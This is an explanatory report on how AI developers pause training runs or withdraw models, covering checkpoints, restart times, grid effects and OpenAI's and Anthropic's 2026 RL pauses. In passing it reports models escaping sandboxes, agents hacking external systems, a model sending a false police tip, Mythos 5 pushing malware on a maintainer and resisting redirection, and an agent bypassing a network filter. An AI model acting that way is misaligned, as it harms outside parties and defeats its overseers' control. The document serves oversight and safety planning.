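# Pausing a frontier training run or withdrawing a deployed model: the steps and the time they take

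## What has to stop, and the intervals that make up a halt

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They write text and computer code, analyse images and, increasingly, operate a computer by themselves. The companies that build them sometimes have to break off a training run, withdraw a model from their own engineers, or end customers' access to a model already on sale. Some of these stops take hours, some take weeks, and some are impossible, depending less on how urgent the danger is than on what stage the model has reached and who has a copy of it.

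### From training run to published weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two simple processing units in a network that passes data through layers of such units. Training adjusts the weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model to get an answer or an action, which is called inference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the stages of developing a model. After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer starts pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, linked together for one job as a cluster. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, so even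 at this early stage the weights may be stored in another company's building.

Post-training refines the pretrained model. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the scores are used to adjust the weights. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers, which makes it easy to score many attempts. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so the end of training is hard to date precisely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

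In pretraining the model only predicts data, but an RL run includes inference, in which the model takes actions, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An RL run can therefore cause trouble outside the cluster while it is still in progress.

The model is then put to use, normally first by the developer's own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models as those deployed within labs "to conduct privileged tasks", and much of the concern is about models that help write the code and run the experiments for their successors. It used to be unclear whether internal use counted as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, found that in most of the cases it examined, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. During internal deployment,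 the weights stay on machines that the developer controls.

Developers release models to outsiders in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and customers use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests). With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Developers also keep some models from general release. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and allowed only a limited release, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

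### Kinds of halt

A halt is any deliberate stop, temporary or permanent, of a training run or of a model's use. News reports tend to call all halts "pauses", which hides whether training or use stopped and whether the stop is permanent.

Pausing a run stops the computation and keeps a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to resume from the same step. Cancelling a run stops it with no intention of resuming. The two can look identical at the time, since a developer that cancels will often keep its checkpoints. OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment in which developers test a model). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company shifted resources towards safety. A pause can be partial, too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspended certain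 cybersecurity tests and paused only its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Withholding a release means keeping a finished or nearly finished model from the public. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The public loses nothing it already had, and withholding the model does not by itself stop the developer's staff from using it.

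Withdrawal ends users' access to a model that has already been released, as when Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for all its customers in June 2026 (Sekulich, 2026, *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns*). In a rollback, the developer replaces the current version or settings with earlier ones, so customers keep some service. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan, notes that a developer may have to withdraw previous versions too when it cannot tell whether going back would fix the problem.

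Deleting the weights means destroying every copy of them. O'Brien and colleagues call this decommissioning and include the physical destruction of equipment. They also list powering off the relevant part of a data centre and placing a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Cutting the power is one way to carry out a halt, and a moratorium is a condition for ending one, so neither is really a separate kind of halt. Their milder measures, such as a cap on prompts per hour, a filter on outputs or a list of blocked users, restrict a model without stopping it. A developer can combine these with a stop, for example by cutting off the general public while keeping access open for a few pre-approved customers, such as emergency services.

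Delaying the start of a training run is different from pausing one, though headlines may describe both as pauses. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said "delayed", but the title of StanislavKrym's forum post reproducing his paragraph, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), used "paused", and NDTV's headline on a story about the company's share-offering documents used "halts". The run had not begun, so there was no computation to stop or state to save, and the only step was the decision to delay.

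Delays are also hard to judge from outside. One commenter under the forum post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. That seems a fair question, and Amodei does not answer it in his paragraph. Anthropic does claim to be using the time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes technical staff moving to safety and security projects, as well as new computing systems meant to protect the weights from theft.

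### Four intervals, and a fifth thing

O'Brien and colleagues mention two early withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days because of hallucinations (fluent false statements). Both figures run from launch to removal, so they don't measure how long the shutdown itself took. Most of that time may have been spent discovering the problem or arguing about it.

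A halt can be divided into four intervals. Noticing lasts from when the problem begins until someone in a position to act recognises it. Deciding lasts from that recognition until the order to halt. Executing lasts from the order until the activity has stopped, and its length is called the execution time. Confirming lasts from then until the developer has good evidence that the activity has stopped.

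The closest scheme in the literature is that of O'Brien and colleagues, which has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Their execution stage starts with the decision itself and includes calls to regulators, notices to customers and the switch to fallback systems. This grouping suits a team writing a response plan, because many of the same people will do all of it in a single afternoon. For measurement, deciding and executing are better kept separate, because they get shorter by different means. A company decides faster if it has settled in advance who may give the order and what evidence is enough. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that some restrictions might trigger automatically where a failure moves quickly, with manual control kept for cases that need thought. Once the order is given, only engineering can make the servers stop sooner.

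Noticing a problem can be by far the longest interval in a halt. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists crude attempts by AI agents (models that act on a computer on their own) to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The evaluation lab Transluce reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September, about sixteen weeks after the later attempt. Transluce could not confidently link the agents to OpenAI, although they behaved like agents it had traced there before, so it remained unclear whose activity had to stop.

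A disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long a company took to notice a problem. Anthropic revealed on 9 October that one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, 83 days earlier, but the company may have known long before the disclosure.

Developers can also allow time to notice problems before they put a model to use. Scripps News reported that Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. If testing finds a fault during that time, the developer has far less to stop.

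Several incidents in 2026 suggest that confirming a halt is more than a formality. Anthropic's filing describes security tests in which four models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. According to NDTV, the test environment had stayed connected to the internet because of an error, despite instructions to disable web access. An order to halt can likewise be given without taking effect.

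Telling a model to stop doesn't count as halting it either. In another test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick the human maintainer of a software project into accepting malware. According to the Associated Press, the company's review found it "very difficult to shift" the model from the attack once it had begun, even after the model received messages that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. To be sure the model has stopped, a developer has to end its processes, revoke the passwords and keys they use, and then look for anything still running.

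The four intervals exclude restoration time, which runs from the halt until normal operation resumes. Restoration includes repair, testing and sometimes convincing other people that the repair worked, and its length has no fixed relation to how long the halt took. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company limits prompts per hour for nearly all its customers for several months after a misuse campaign. Often nobody can say in advance when normal operation will resume. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

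### Two meanings of "reversible"

When people call a halt or a release "reversible," they may mean that the developer can undo the halt or that it can undo the release.

A developer can resume a paused training run if it has a good checkpoint, and can reverse a withdrawal by switching access back on. If it deletes the last copy of the weights, it would have to train the model again.

A developer that hosts its model can end access for everybody, but one that has published the weights cannot, because other people hold copies. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. They say the developer gives up powers that include gating access, monitoring use and rolling back. The framework comes jointly from Concordia AI, a safety organisation,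 and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so it is not the work of opponents of open release. O'Brien and colleagues had already left open models out of their plan because they thought its restrictions would be largely unenforceable there.

A developer may be able to undo a model's release but not its halt, or the reverse. If a company deletes every copy of a model that it only ever hosted, it has completely undone the release but can never undo the halt. If it takes down the download page of an open model, it can restore the page at any time, but taking it down doesn't undo the release. Theft makes a hosted model more like an open one, because the thief can run it whatever the developer switches off. Anthropic wants to guard its weights better before training the next model, which would directly affect whether it could later stop that model.

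In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model at 9:00 on a Monday, and a certain kind of request gets it to produce working malware. The company may only host the model, or it may have published the weights that morning.

| Interval | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 hours: at 15:00 on Tuesday an outside researcher's warning reaches a manager who understands it | 30 hours, with the same warning |
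| Deciding | 5 hours of argument; the order comes at 20:00 | 5 hours |
| Executing | 2 hours to close the app, the API and a cloud partner's service | 10 minutes to remove the download page, but 2,000 people already have the file and their copies still run |
| Confirming | 3 hours of checking logs, until 1:00 on Wednesday | impossible: the company has no logs of other people's machines |
| Restoration time | 72 hours, until a repaired model returns at 22:00 on Friday | 10 minutes to put the page back, if the company wants to |

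The hosted model's fault was open to users for 37 hours, and executing the halt took 2 of them. An instant off-switch would have cut the total to 35 hours, while an automatic trigger that avoided the five-hour argument would have cut it to 32. The company could undo both the release and the halt, but users kept any malware they had already obtained.

With published weights, the first 35 hours are the same. This assumption favors the company, which could no longer watch for misuse itself. The company can undo its halt faster than in the hosted case, but the activity it wanted to stop continues in up to 2,000 places, so the execution time has no end point to measure.

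## Saving, stopping and restarting a large training run

Carrying out the order is usually the shortest part of halting a pretraining run. Once someone with authority has given it, the computation can end within minutes, with almost no lost work. The harder jobs are checking that the saved copy works, taking a very large electrical load off the grid, and resuming weeks later on machines and software that have changed. RL runs are more complicated to halt because the model is acting while it trains.

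### The steps of a planned stop

Training advances in steps. In each step, every GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of accelerator chip) processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The GPUs then exchange these corrections, called gradients, and all apply the same update. On roughly 100,000 GPUs at Meta, a normal step takes about 20 seconds, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

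The natural place to stop is between two steps, when the GPUs together hold one consistent version of the model. An operator who receives the order lets the current step finish, has the job write a checkpoint, and ends the job once the write is complete. This involves closing the processes on every machine and switching off the software that relaunches the job after a crash, which would otherwise restart it. Someone then checks the saved copy. It makes sense to decide what to do with the machines only after that check. The developer can hold them idle for the same run, lend them to another project or return them to a cloud provider.

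In an emergency, the operator can kill the job immediately and lose whatever the run has computed since its last checkpoint. The loss depends on how often the run saves. Runs with larger checkpoints generally save less often because each save takes longer.

### What a checkpoint holds

To continue a run, a checkpoint needs more than the weights. Adam, the usual family of optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each change. Without those averages, a resumed run would make badly sized changes until they had built up again, so the checkpoint includes them. It also includes the run's position in the training data (so that the run neither repeats nor skips examples), the random seeds that fix things like the order of shuffling, and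 the step count, all of which take up very little space.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a checkpoint size of about 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters (weights). That is 12 bytes per parameter, four for the weight at full precision and four for each of the optimizer's two averages. At this size per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs 12 TB. Saving that takes 12 seconds if the storage accepts 1 TB per second, or two minutes if it accepts 100 GB per second. Meta's engineers mention in passing a model with two trillion parameters, whose checkpoints would be 24 TB.

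Running a model requires only its weights, which take up much less space than a full training checkpoint, often two bytes per parameter, or 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory that the Adam optimizer needs at six times that of the weights, which is consistent with this difference. The checkpoint of a paused run contains a working model, trained up to that point, so pausing training doesn't prevent the developer from using it. A developer that keeps only the weights can still use the model but can't resume the run exactly where it stopped.

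On a large run, each GPU writes its own piece of the checkpoint. If 10,000 GPUs share the trillion-parameter model, they each write 1.2 GB at the same time, and one missing piece can make the whole checkpoint unusable. *BitSnap* (2025), which describes a system for compressing checkpoints, gives an example with four GPUs that save every 20 steps. When one GPU fails to copy its part at step 100, the system discards that checkpoint and the run goes back to step 80.

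Falling back like this is fine after a crash, but a developer planning a long pause can do better by testing the last checkpoint while the machines are still there to write another one. The most convincing test is to load it, run a few steps and compare the results with the original run. ByteDance's engineers sometimes do a similar check when they restart on purpose after changing the code. They go back several steps and check that the loss (the measure of the model's prediction error) matches the earlier curve bit for bit.

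### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on writing, and saving too rarely wastes work whenever the run fails. The standard compromise is the Young–Daly rule, which comes from scientific supercomputing and needs only a little calculus. Let *C* be the time to write a checkpoint, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Writing takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure strikes at a random point in an interval and so destroys *T*/2 of work on average, and since there is one failure every *M*, that costs a further fraction *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when

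*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*).

With a write time of 1 minute and a failure every 180 minutes, *T* is √360, or about 19 minutes. The run then loses about 5% of its time to writing and another 5% to repeating lost work. A stop without warning loses a little over nine minutes of progress on average, which is half an interval. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), this average holds whatever the statistical pattern of the failures.

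Daly's refinement takes account of the time needed to recover, as does a version by Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, who work at the chip-maker NVIDIA. Putting a ten-minute recovery into their formula moves the interval from 19 minutes to about 20 and a half, which hardly matters. Failure rates matter more. With a failure every 18 minutes and the same one-minute write, the simple rule gives six minutes, and by then a third of the time is going on saving and repeating, before any recovery. (The approximation is also getting shaky there, since it assumes that failures are rare compared with the interval.)

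A deliberate stop avoids most of this, because the operator can order a checkpoint at the next step boundary instead of waiting for the scheduled one. Killing a run outright loses the nine minutes, or roughly 16,000 GPU-hours on 100,000 GPUs. That is a significant expense, but a developer seriously worried about what a run is doing has little reason to hesitate over it.

The rule assumes, though, that faults are detected quickly. Saxena and colleagues note that when detection is very slow, the best interval is at least as long as the detection delay. Checkpoints saved between the fault and its discovery contain the fault. Similarly, if a model picked up some unwanted behaviour three weeks before anybody noticed, resuming from the latest checkpoint would bring the behaviour back. The developer needs an older checkpoint and may not have one. At one save every 19 minutes, the trillion-parameter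 run would produce about 900 TB a day, and nobody keeps all of that. The team behind K2, a model with 65 billion parameters, saved 360 checkpoints, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). A developer decides months in advance how far back it can go, probably based on storage cost.

### Asynchronous and in-memory saves

The simplest way to save is to stop training until the file is on disk. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) models the alternative, in which training continues during the save at a fraction ω of its normal speed. A save of length *C* then loses (1 − ω)*C* of computing time, which ranges from all of *C* if training stops (ω = 0) to none if it continues at full speed (ω = 1).

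Modern training runs lose little time to saving because they save asynchronously. The GPUs quickly copy their state into the servers' ordinary memory, and training continues while a background process moves the copy to storage. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 30 to 60 seconds for a blocking save and under one second of interruption for an asynchronous one. Wan and colleagues tested saving after every step with a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384 GPUs. Blocking saves interrupted training for 13 seconds each time and cut useful computation to 43% of normal. ByteDance's system interrupted training for 0.02 seconds each time and kept useful computation at 99%.

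The copying in an asynchronous save still shares the machines with the training. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which presents another asynchronous system, warns that in bad cases an asynchronous save can be slower than a blocking one.

ByteDance gets its speed partly by avoiding remote storage. Each GPU's state is saved to the memory and local disk of its own server, and a second copy goes to a server in a different part of the job, so that losing one machine, or even one group of machines, can't destroy both copies. After a crash, the surviving machines reload from these nearby copies. This design works very well for crashes but is unsafe for long pauses, because memory is erased when the power goes off and the local disks go with the machines when another team takes them over. The last checkpoint before a long pause therefore has to be written to durable storage, which takes the same two minutes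 at 100 GB per second, even if the save interrupts training only briefly.

### How often large runs stop already

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for a 405-billion-parameter model, on about 16,000 GPUs, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned. About 78% of the other 419 had confirmed or suspected hardware causes.

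Newer reports give failure rates for other job sizes. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. The K2 team, using 480 GPUs, had hardware faults almost every week. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs they give one failure every 18 minutes, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another.

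| GPUs | Interruptions | GPU-hours between interruptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | almost weekly (hardware faults only) | about 80,000 | *LLM360 K2* |
| 1,024 | every 7.9 hours | about 8,000 | *TrainMover* |
| 16,000 | every 2.8 hours | about 45,000 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 32,000 | every 2.6 hours, assuming 8 GPUs per server | about 83,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 100,000 | every 18 minutes | about 30,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |

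The third column is the number of GPUs times the hours between interruptions. It varies by a factor of ten with no clear trend by size, so the age of the hardware and the skill of the people running it must matter a great deal, though the teams also count interruptions differently. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that better attribution of faults made failures 3.3 times less frequent on NVIDIA's cluster.

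Some faults take far longer to diagnose than to recover from. In the 32,000-GPU run, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, in which a machine kept running but produced wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to huge values.

### What a restart takes

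Salpekar and colleagues also break down the restart, which takes up to ten minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If the job releases all its machines and requests them again, finding machines can take up to five minutes, and keeping a few spares on standby removes most of that delay. The GPUs then open communication channels with one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Each machine starts its software, fetches its part of the checkpoint and runs a health check. The first training step can then take several minutes, because the software compiles code and loads data that it will reuse in later steps.

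These numbers reflect a lot of engineering. Meta uses its own modified version of the communication software, while *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for opening the channels with only 2,048 GPUs. In ByteDance's test on 16,384 GPUs, updating the training code took 768 seconds when the whole job went back in the queue, and 65 seconds when the machines and their software were left in place.

A 100,000-GPU run would spend ten of every 18 minutes recovering from failures, leaving only 44% of its time for training. Meta addresses this by splitting the run into groups of several thousand GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. This cuts the stall to about three minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

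### Does this make a pause routine?

Large training runs stop several times a day, and the software to save and reload them is in constant use. Engineers also often stop runs deliberately. At ByteDance, people stopping jobs to change code or data accounted for 9,582 of some 55,000 incidents in three months, or 17.3%. A developer whose cluster crashes every three hours could stop a run without a special procedure, by not restarting it after the next crash, though a deliberate pause may involve more than stopping the run.

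This part of the argument is sound. Stopping a large pretraining run for an hour or a day would endanger the run only if the system were badly built.

The crash record shows only that runs can stop and start again within minutes, on nearly the same machines, with the same software and the same people on call. It doesn't cover a six-week stop. The ByteDance percentage also covers 778,135 jobs, most of which must have been small. In the two large production runs that Wan and colleagues describe in detail, on 9,600 GPUs, there were 20 deliberate restarts in three months and 31 in one month, all to install new code. To avoid extra stops, ByteDance lets less urgent changes wait for the next crash, for up to 24 hours by default.

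Automatic recovery from crashes, however frequent, gives a team no practice at deciding to pause a run and keeping it stopped. When hardware fails, nobody has to decide anything, and everyone involved wants the run back as soon as possible. In a pause, the same engineers have to keep the run stopped against their own habits and schedules, and someone senior has to accept the delay.

Meta's design may also produce less evidence about full restarts over time. Once most failures stop only one group, the whole run rarely goes down, as intended. Engineers then get much less practice at restarting the full run from cold, which a long pause depends on, than the failure rate suggests.

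### Why a sudden stop disturbs the power supply

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. When a large consumer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce more than is used, and frequency and voltage rise. AI clusters are unusual consumers because tens of thousands of GPUs work in lockstep, so their power draw rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to shield the grid from these swings, reports that an NVIDIA H100 draws about 80% less power almost instantly when it goes from calculating to communicating.

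*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that power demand swings by tens or hundreds of megawatts during ordinary training, mostly at rates between one swing every five seconds and three per second. Repeated swings at these rates can cause resonance, in which oscillations build up, in long transmission lines and the shafts of power-station turbines. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW and set off a disturbance that ended only when the plant came off the grid.

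Shutting down a job disturbs the power supply differently, with a single large drop in consumption that does not reverse. Meta's Llama 3 report lists the startup and shutdown of an entire training job among the times when tens of thousands of GPUs change their power consumption together. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW site with 83,000 GPUs that Meta is expanding into a one-gigawatt cluster.

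Two recent events show what happens when that sort of load disappears, although neither involved a training job ending. In both, data centres responded to a fault on a transmission line by switching to other power or shutting down equipment. One event took about 1,500 MW off the grid, and operators had to remove equipment that supports the voltage to bring the voltage back to normal, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. In the other, on 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia dropped roughly 3,000 MW and grid frequency spiked, according to Henry's *Large Load Risk*. A gigawatt cluster whose job ended abruptly would cause a similar but smaller shock.

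Utilities therefore limit how fast a large customer may reduce its draw, in megawatts per second. To stay within these limits, the GPUs keep drawing power after the useful work has ended. On NVIDIA's GB200 chips, the operator can program a minimum power level, how long an idle GPU stays at that level, and how fast its draw then falls. If the job resumes during the delay, the load on the grid barely changes. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes the same idea in a newer system, where a "power burner" mode takes over if a job ends abruptly and then gradually reduces the draw.

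Batteries or capacitors would waste less energy. The newer system has capacitors, but they store 65 joules per GPU, which a GPU drawing 1,000 watts uses up in 0.065 seconds. That is enough to smooth rapid power swings but not to help with a shutdown. Choukse and colleagues considered larger stores and concluded that they might not be worth building for something as rare as a shutdown.

If a utility allowed a reduction of 10 MW per minute (an invented figure, since limits vary from place to place), a 150 MW cluster would take 15 minutes to reach zero and would use about 19 MWh on the way down. This doesn't delay the halt, because the model stops learning when the job ends and the GPUs do only meaningless arithmetic during the ramp-down. But the job has to end in a way that leaves the power smoothing running. In the GB200, the chip's own power controller does the smoothing. A software version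 that Microsoft tried runs alongside the training job on the same GPU, and a fault in one can bring down the other, so the power could still drop all at once after a crash.

O'Brien and colleagues include cutting the electricity to part of a data centre among their emergency measures. This skips both the checkpoint and the gradual reduction in power. It might be right in an extreme case, but an operator who can still kill the processes gets the same result for the model without the sudden loss of power.

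In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC asked grid planners to collect the fastest rates at which each computing site expects its power use to fall and rise, and to study cases in which customers cut their own load. The alert creates no obligations. A developer can still telephone the grid operator before stopping a very large run, and NERC asked operators to set up lines of communication for such purposes.

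### Suspending a reinforcement-learning run

Pretraining runs as a single job, while an RL run, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic suspended in 2026, consists of several programs working together. One set of GPUs, the trainer, holds the full state and updates the weights. Other GPUs run copies of the model that attempt tasks, each attempt in its own environment, often a simulated computer. Other programs score the attempts and queue the results for the trainer. The trainer sends out new weights from time to time, so at any moment different copies may be running slightly different versions of the model.

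After the trainer stops, the copies of the model can keep acting in their environments with the last weights they received, so a company could truthfully announce that it had paused training while thousands of agents kept working. If the concern is what the model does, operators should cut the environments' network access first, then shut down the copies, close the environments, and finally save and stop the trainer.

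The attempts in progress have no equivalent in pretraining. Take 20,000 attempts of four hours each, all started at different times. There are roughly three ways to deal with them, none of them good:

- Let them finish. The last one ends after four hours, and the model keeps acting until then, which defeats the purpose of a safety halt.
- Throw them away. On average each is half done, so the run loses 40,000 attempt-hours, far more than the nine minutes at stake in pretraining.
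- Freeze them by saving each environment's files and memory. Anything outside the environment doesn't freeze with it. Logins expire, connections drop, and by the time the attempt resumes the model may have different weights from the ones that began it.

A compromise, such as waiting an hour and discarding the attempts that haven't finished, can tilt the model towards short tasks if it is trained on that batch. If half the tasks take ten minutes and half take four hours, then after an hour all the short attempts in progress will have finished but only about a quarter of the long ones. The distortion is small if it happens once, and if someone notices it, they can easily fix it by discarding the whole batch.

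In a safety halt, it is probably best to copy the environments that look suspicious and then discard the attempts. Deleting everything without copying is quickest, but it destroys the record of what the model was doing, which investigators will want to see.

The checkpoint must include more kinds of data, though it is not much larger. Besides the trainer's state, the developer needs the list of tasks already given out, the queue of scored attempts, and the exact versions of the environments and scoring programs. The machines that run copies of the model keep no lasting state, so they can resume work once the weights are reloaded.

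### After a long pause

Restarting after a short pause means going through the steps that Salpekar and colleagues timed at ten minutes in total. After a pause of weeks or months, each of those steps can go wrong in new ways.

The machines a paused run was using may not be available when it restarts. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains that the Salamandra models were first trained on a brand-new cluster, but once it was opened to other users, every restart had to queue until enough machines were free. A company that lends a paused run's cluster to other projects faces the same problem, and those projects will have deadlines too. If the run restarts on fewer or different machines, the engineers have to divide the checkpoint up differently, and Wan and colleagues list mistakes in this step among the causes of jobs that hang.

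A paused run's software also goes out of date. Training hardware needs frequent firmware updates and security patches, and the people maintaining the cluster won't delay those for a paused run. A developer can store the run's own software as a complete package and reinstall it later, but the package then has to work with newer drivers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the trouble that mismatched versions caused for Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Its engineers had compilation failures because one programming tool didn't yet support the version of NVIDIA's software that their new chips used. When they expanded the job from 16 machines to 60, one measure of training speed fell by 22% until they retuned the setup. Solar Open was a new run, but a run resumed on different hardware would need much the same work.

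Newer software can also change the arithmetic slightly, which makes the bit-for-bit comparison fail even though nothing is wrong. Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off some speed optimisations to make training exactly repeatable on a single machine. After a long pause, engineers may have to settle for a loss curve that looks about right. If something odd appears a week later, they may then have to work out whether the checkpoint, the new software or a bad machine caused it. Wan and colleagues describe the same ambiguity after ordinary code changes, and it is one reason they prefer to leave the machines alone. As a modest precaution, engineers could reload the checkpoint on a few machines every couple of weeks during the pause and fix whatever has broken.

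The staff's knowledge of a run is harder to save than its files. The person who knows which warnings are harmless and why the team lowered the learning rate in the second month may have moved to another project by the time the run resumes. A detailed logbook helps, but teams seldom publish theirs and may not keep one good enough for a newcomer to use.

Finally, the company may find better training methods during the pause, which can make starting again look more attractive than completing a model designed half a year earlier. A run that the developer paused in good faith can end up cancelled this way without anyone deciding to cancel it.

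## How OpenAI and Anthropic paused reinforcement-learning runs in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their RL training for safety reasons. The public record is mostly company posts written afterward and news stories, which differ on some dates.

### OpenAI in August

OpenAI had several overlapping halts in August. The one with the clearest date concerned Astra, then an unreleased model. After a few days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties capability levels to safeguards, defines this level. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

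The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger encryption and protection of the weights, and extra monitoring. Jobs that already met them could continue, and each of the others stayed paused until it complied, so the pause had no single end date. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Some slowing had started before the announcement, since a member of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research".

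OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no dates but described the pause in the past tense, so the pause had presumably ended by 18 August and begun by about 4 August, before the Astra announcement. OpenAI linked the pause to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It used the time to harden its research environments, red-team them (attack them itself to find weaknesses), and extend monitoring to more runs.

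OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer than the two-week pause. During the hold, the company ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began when the two-week pause did, it lasted at least 24 days. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

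Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued throughout the pause. Some Astra training and evaluation had passed the new requirements by 18 August, but OpenAI admitted that a "significant number" of Astra workloads (separate computing jobs) were still waiting.

### The September run and the wider pause

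On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI RL run found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had intended the agent to have no live internet access. In response, the company stopped that run and then paused the other work on its most capable models. Many news stories reported these two decisions as one.

Stopping the run took longer than it should have. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The run did not stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Ending a job takes minutes,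 so most of that time was probably spent working out what to do.

A month earlier, OpenAI had introduced a rule for this kind of situation. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but under OpenAI's wording, people decide to pause. It isn't public whether the September alert had the highest priority. If it did, the teams took about five times as long as the rule allows.

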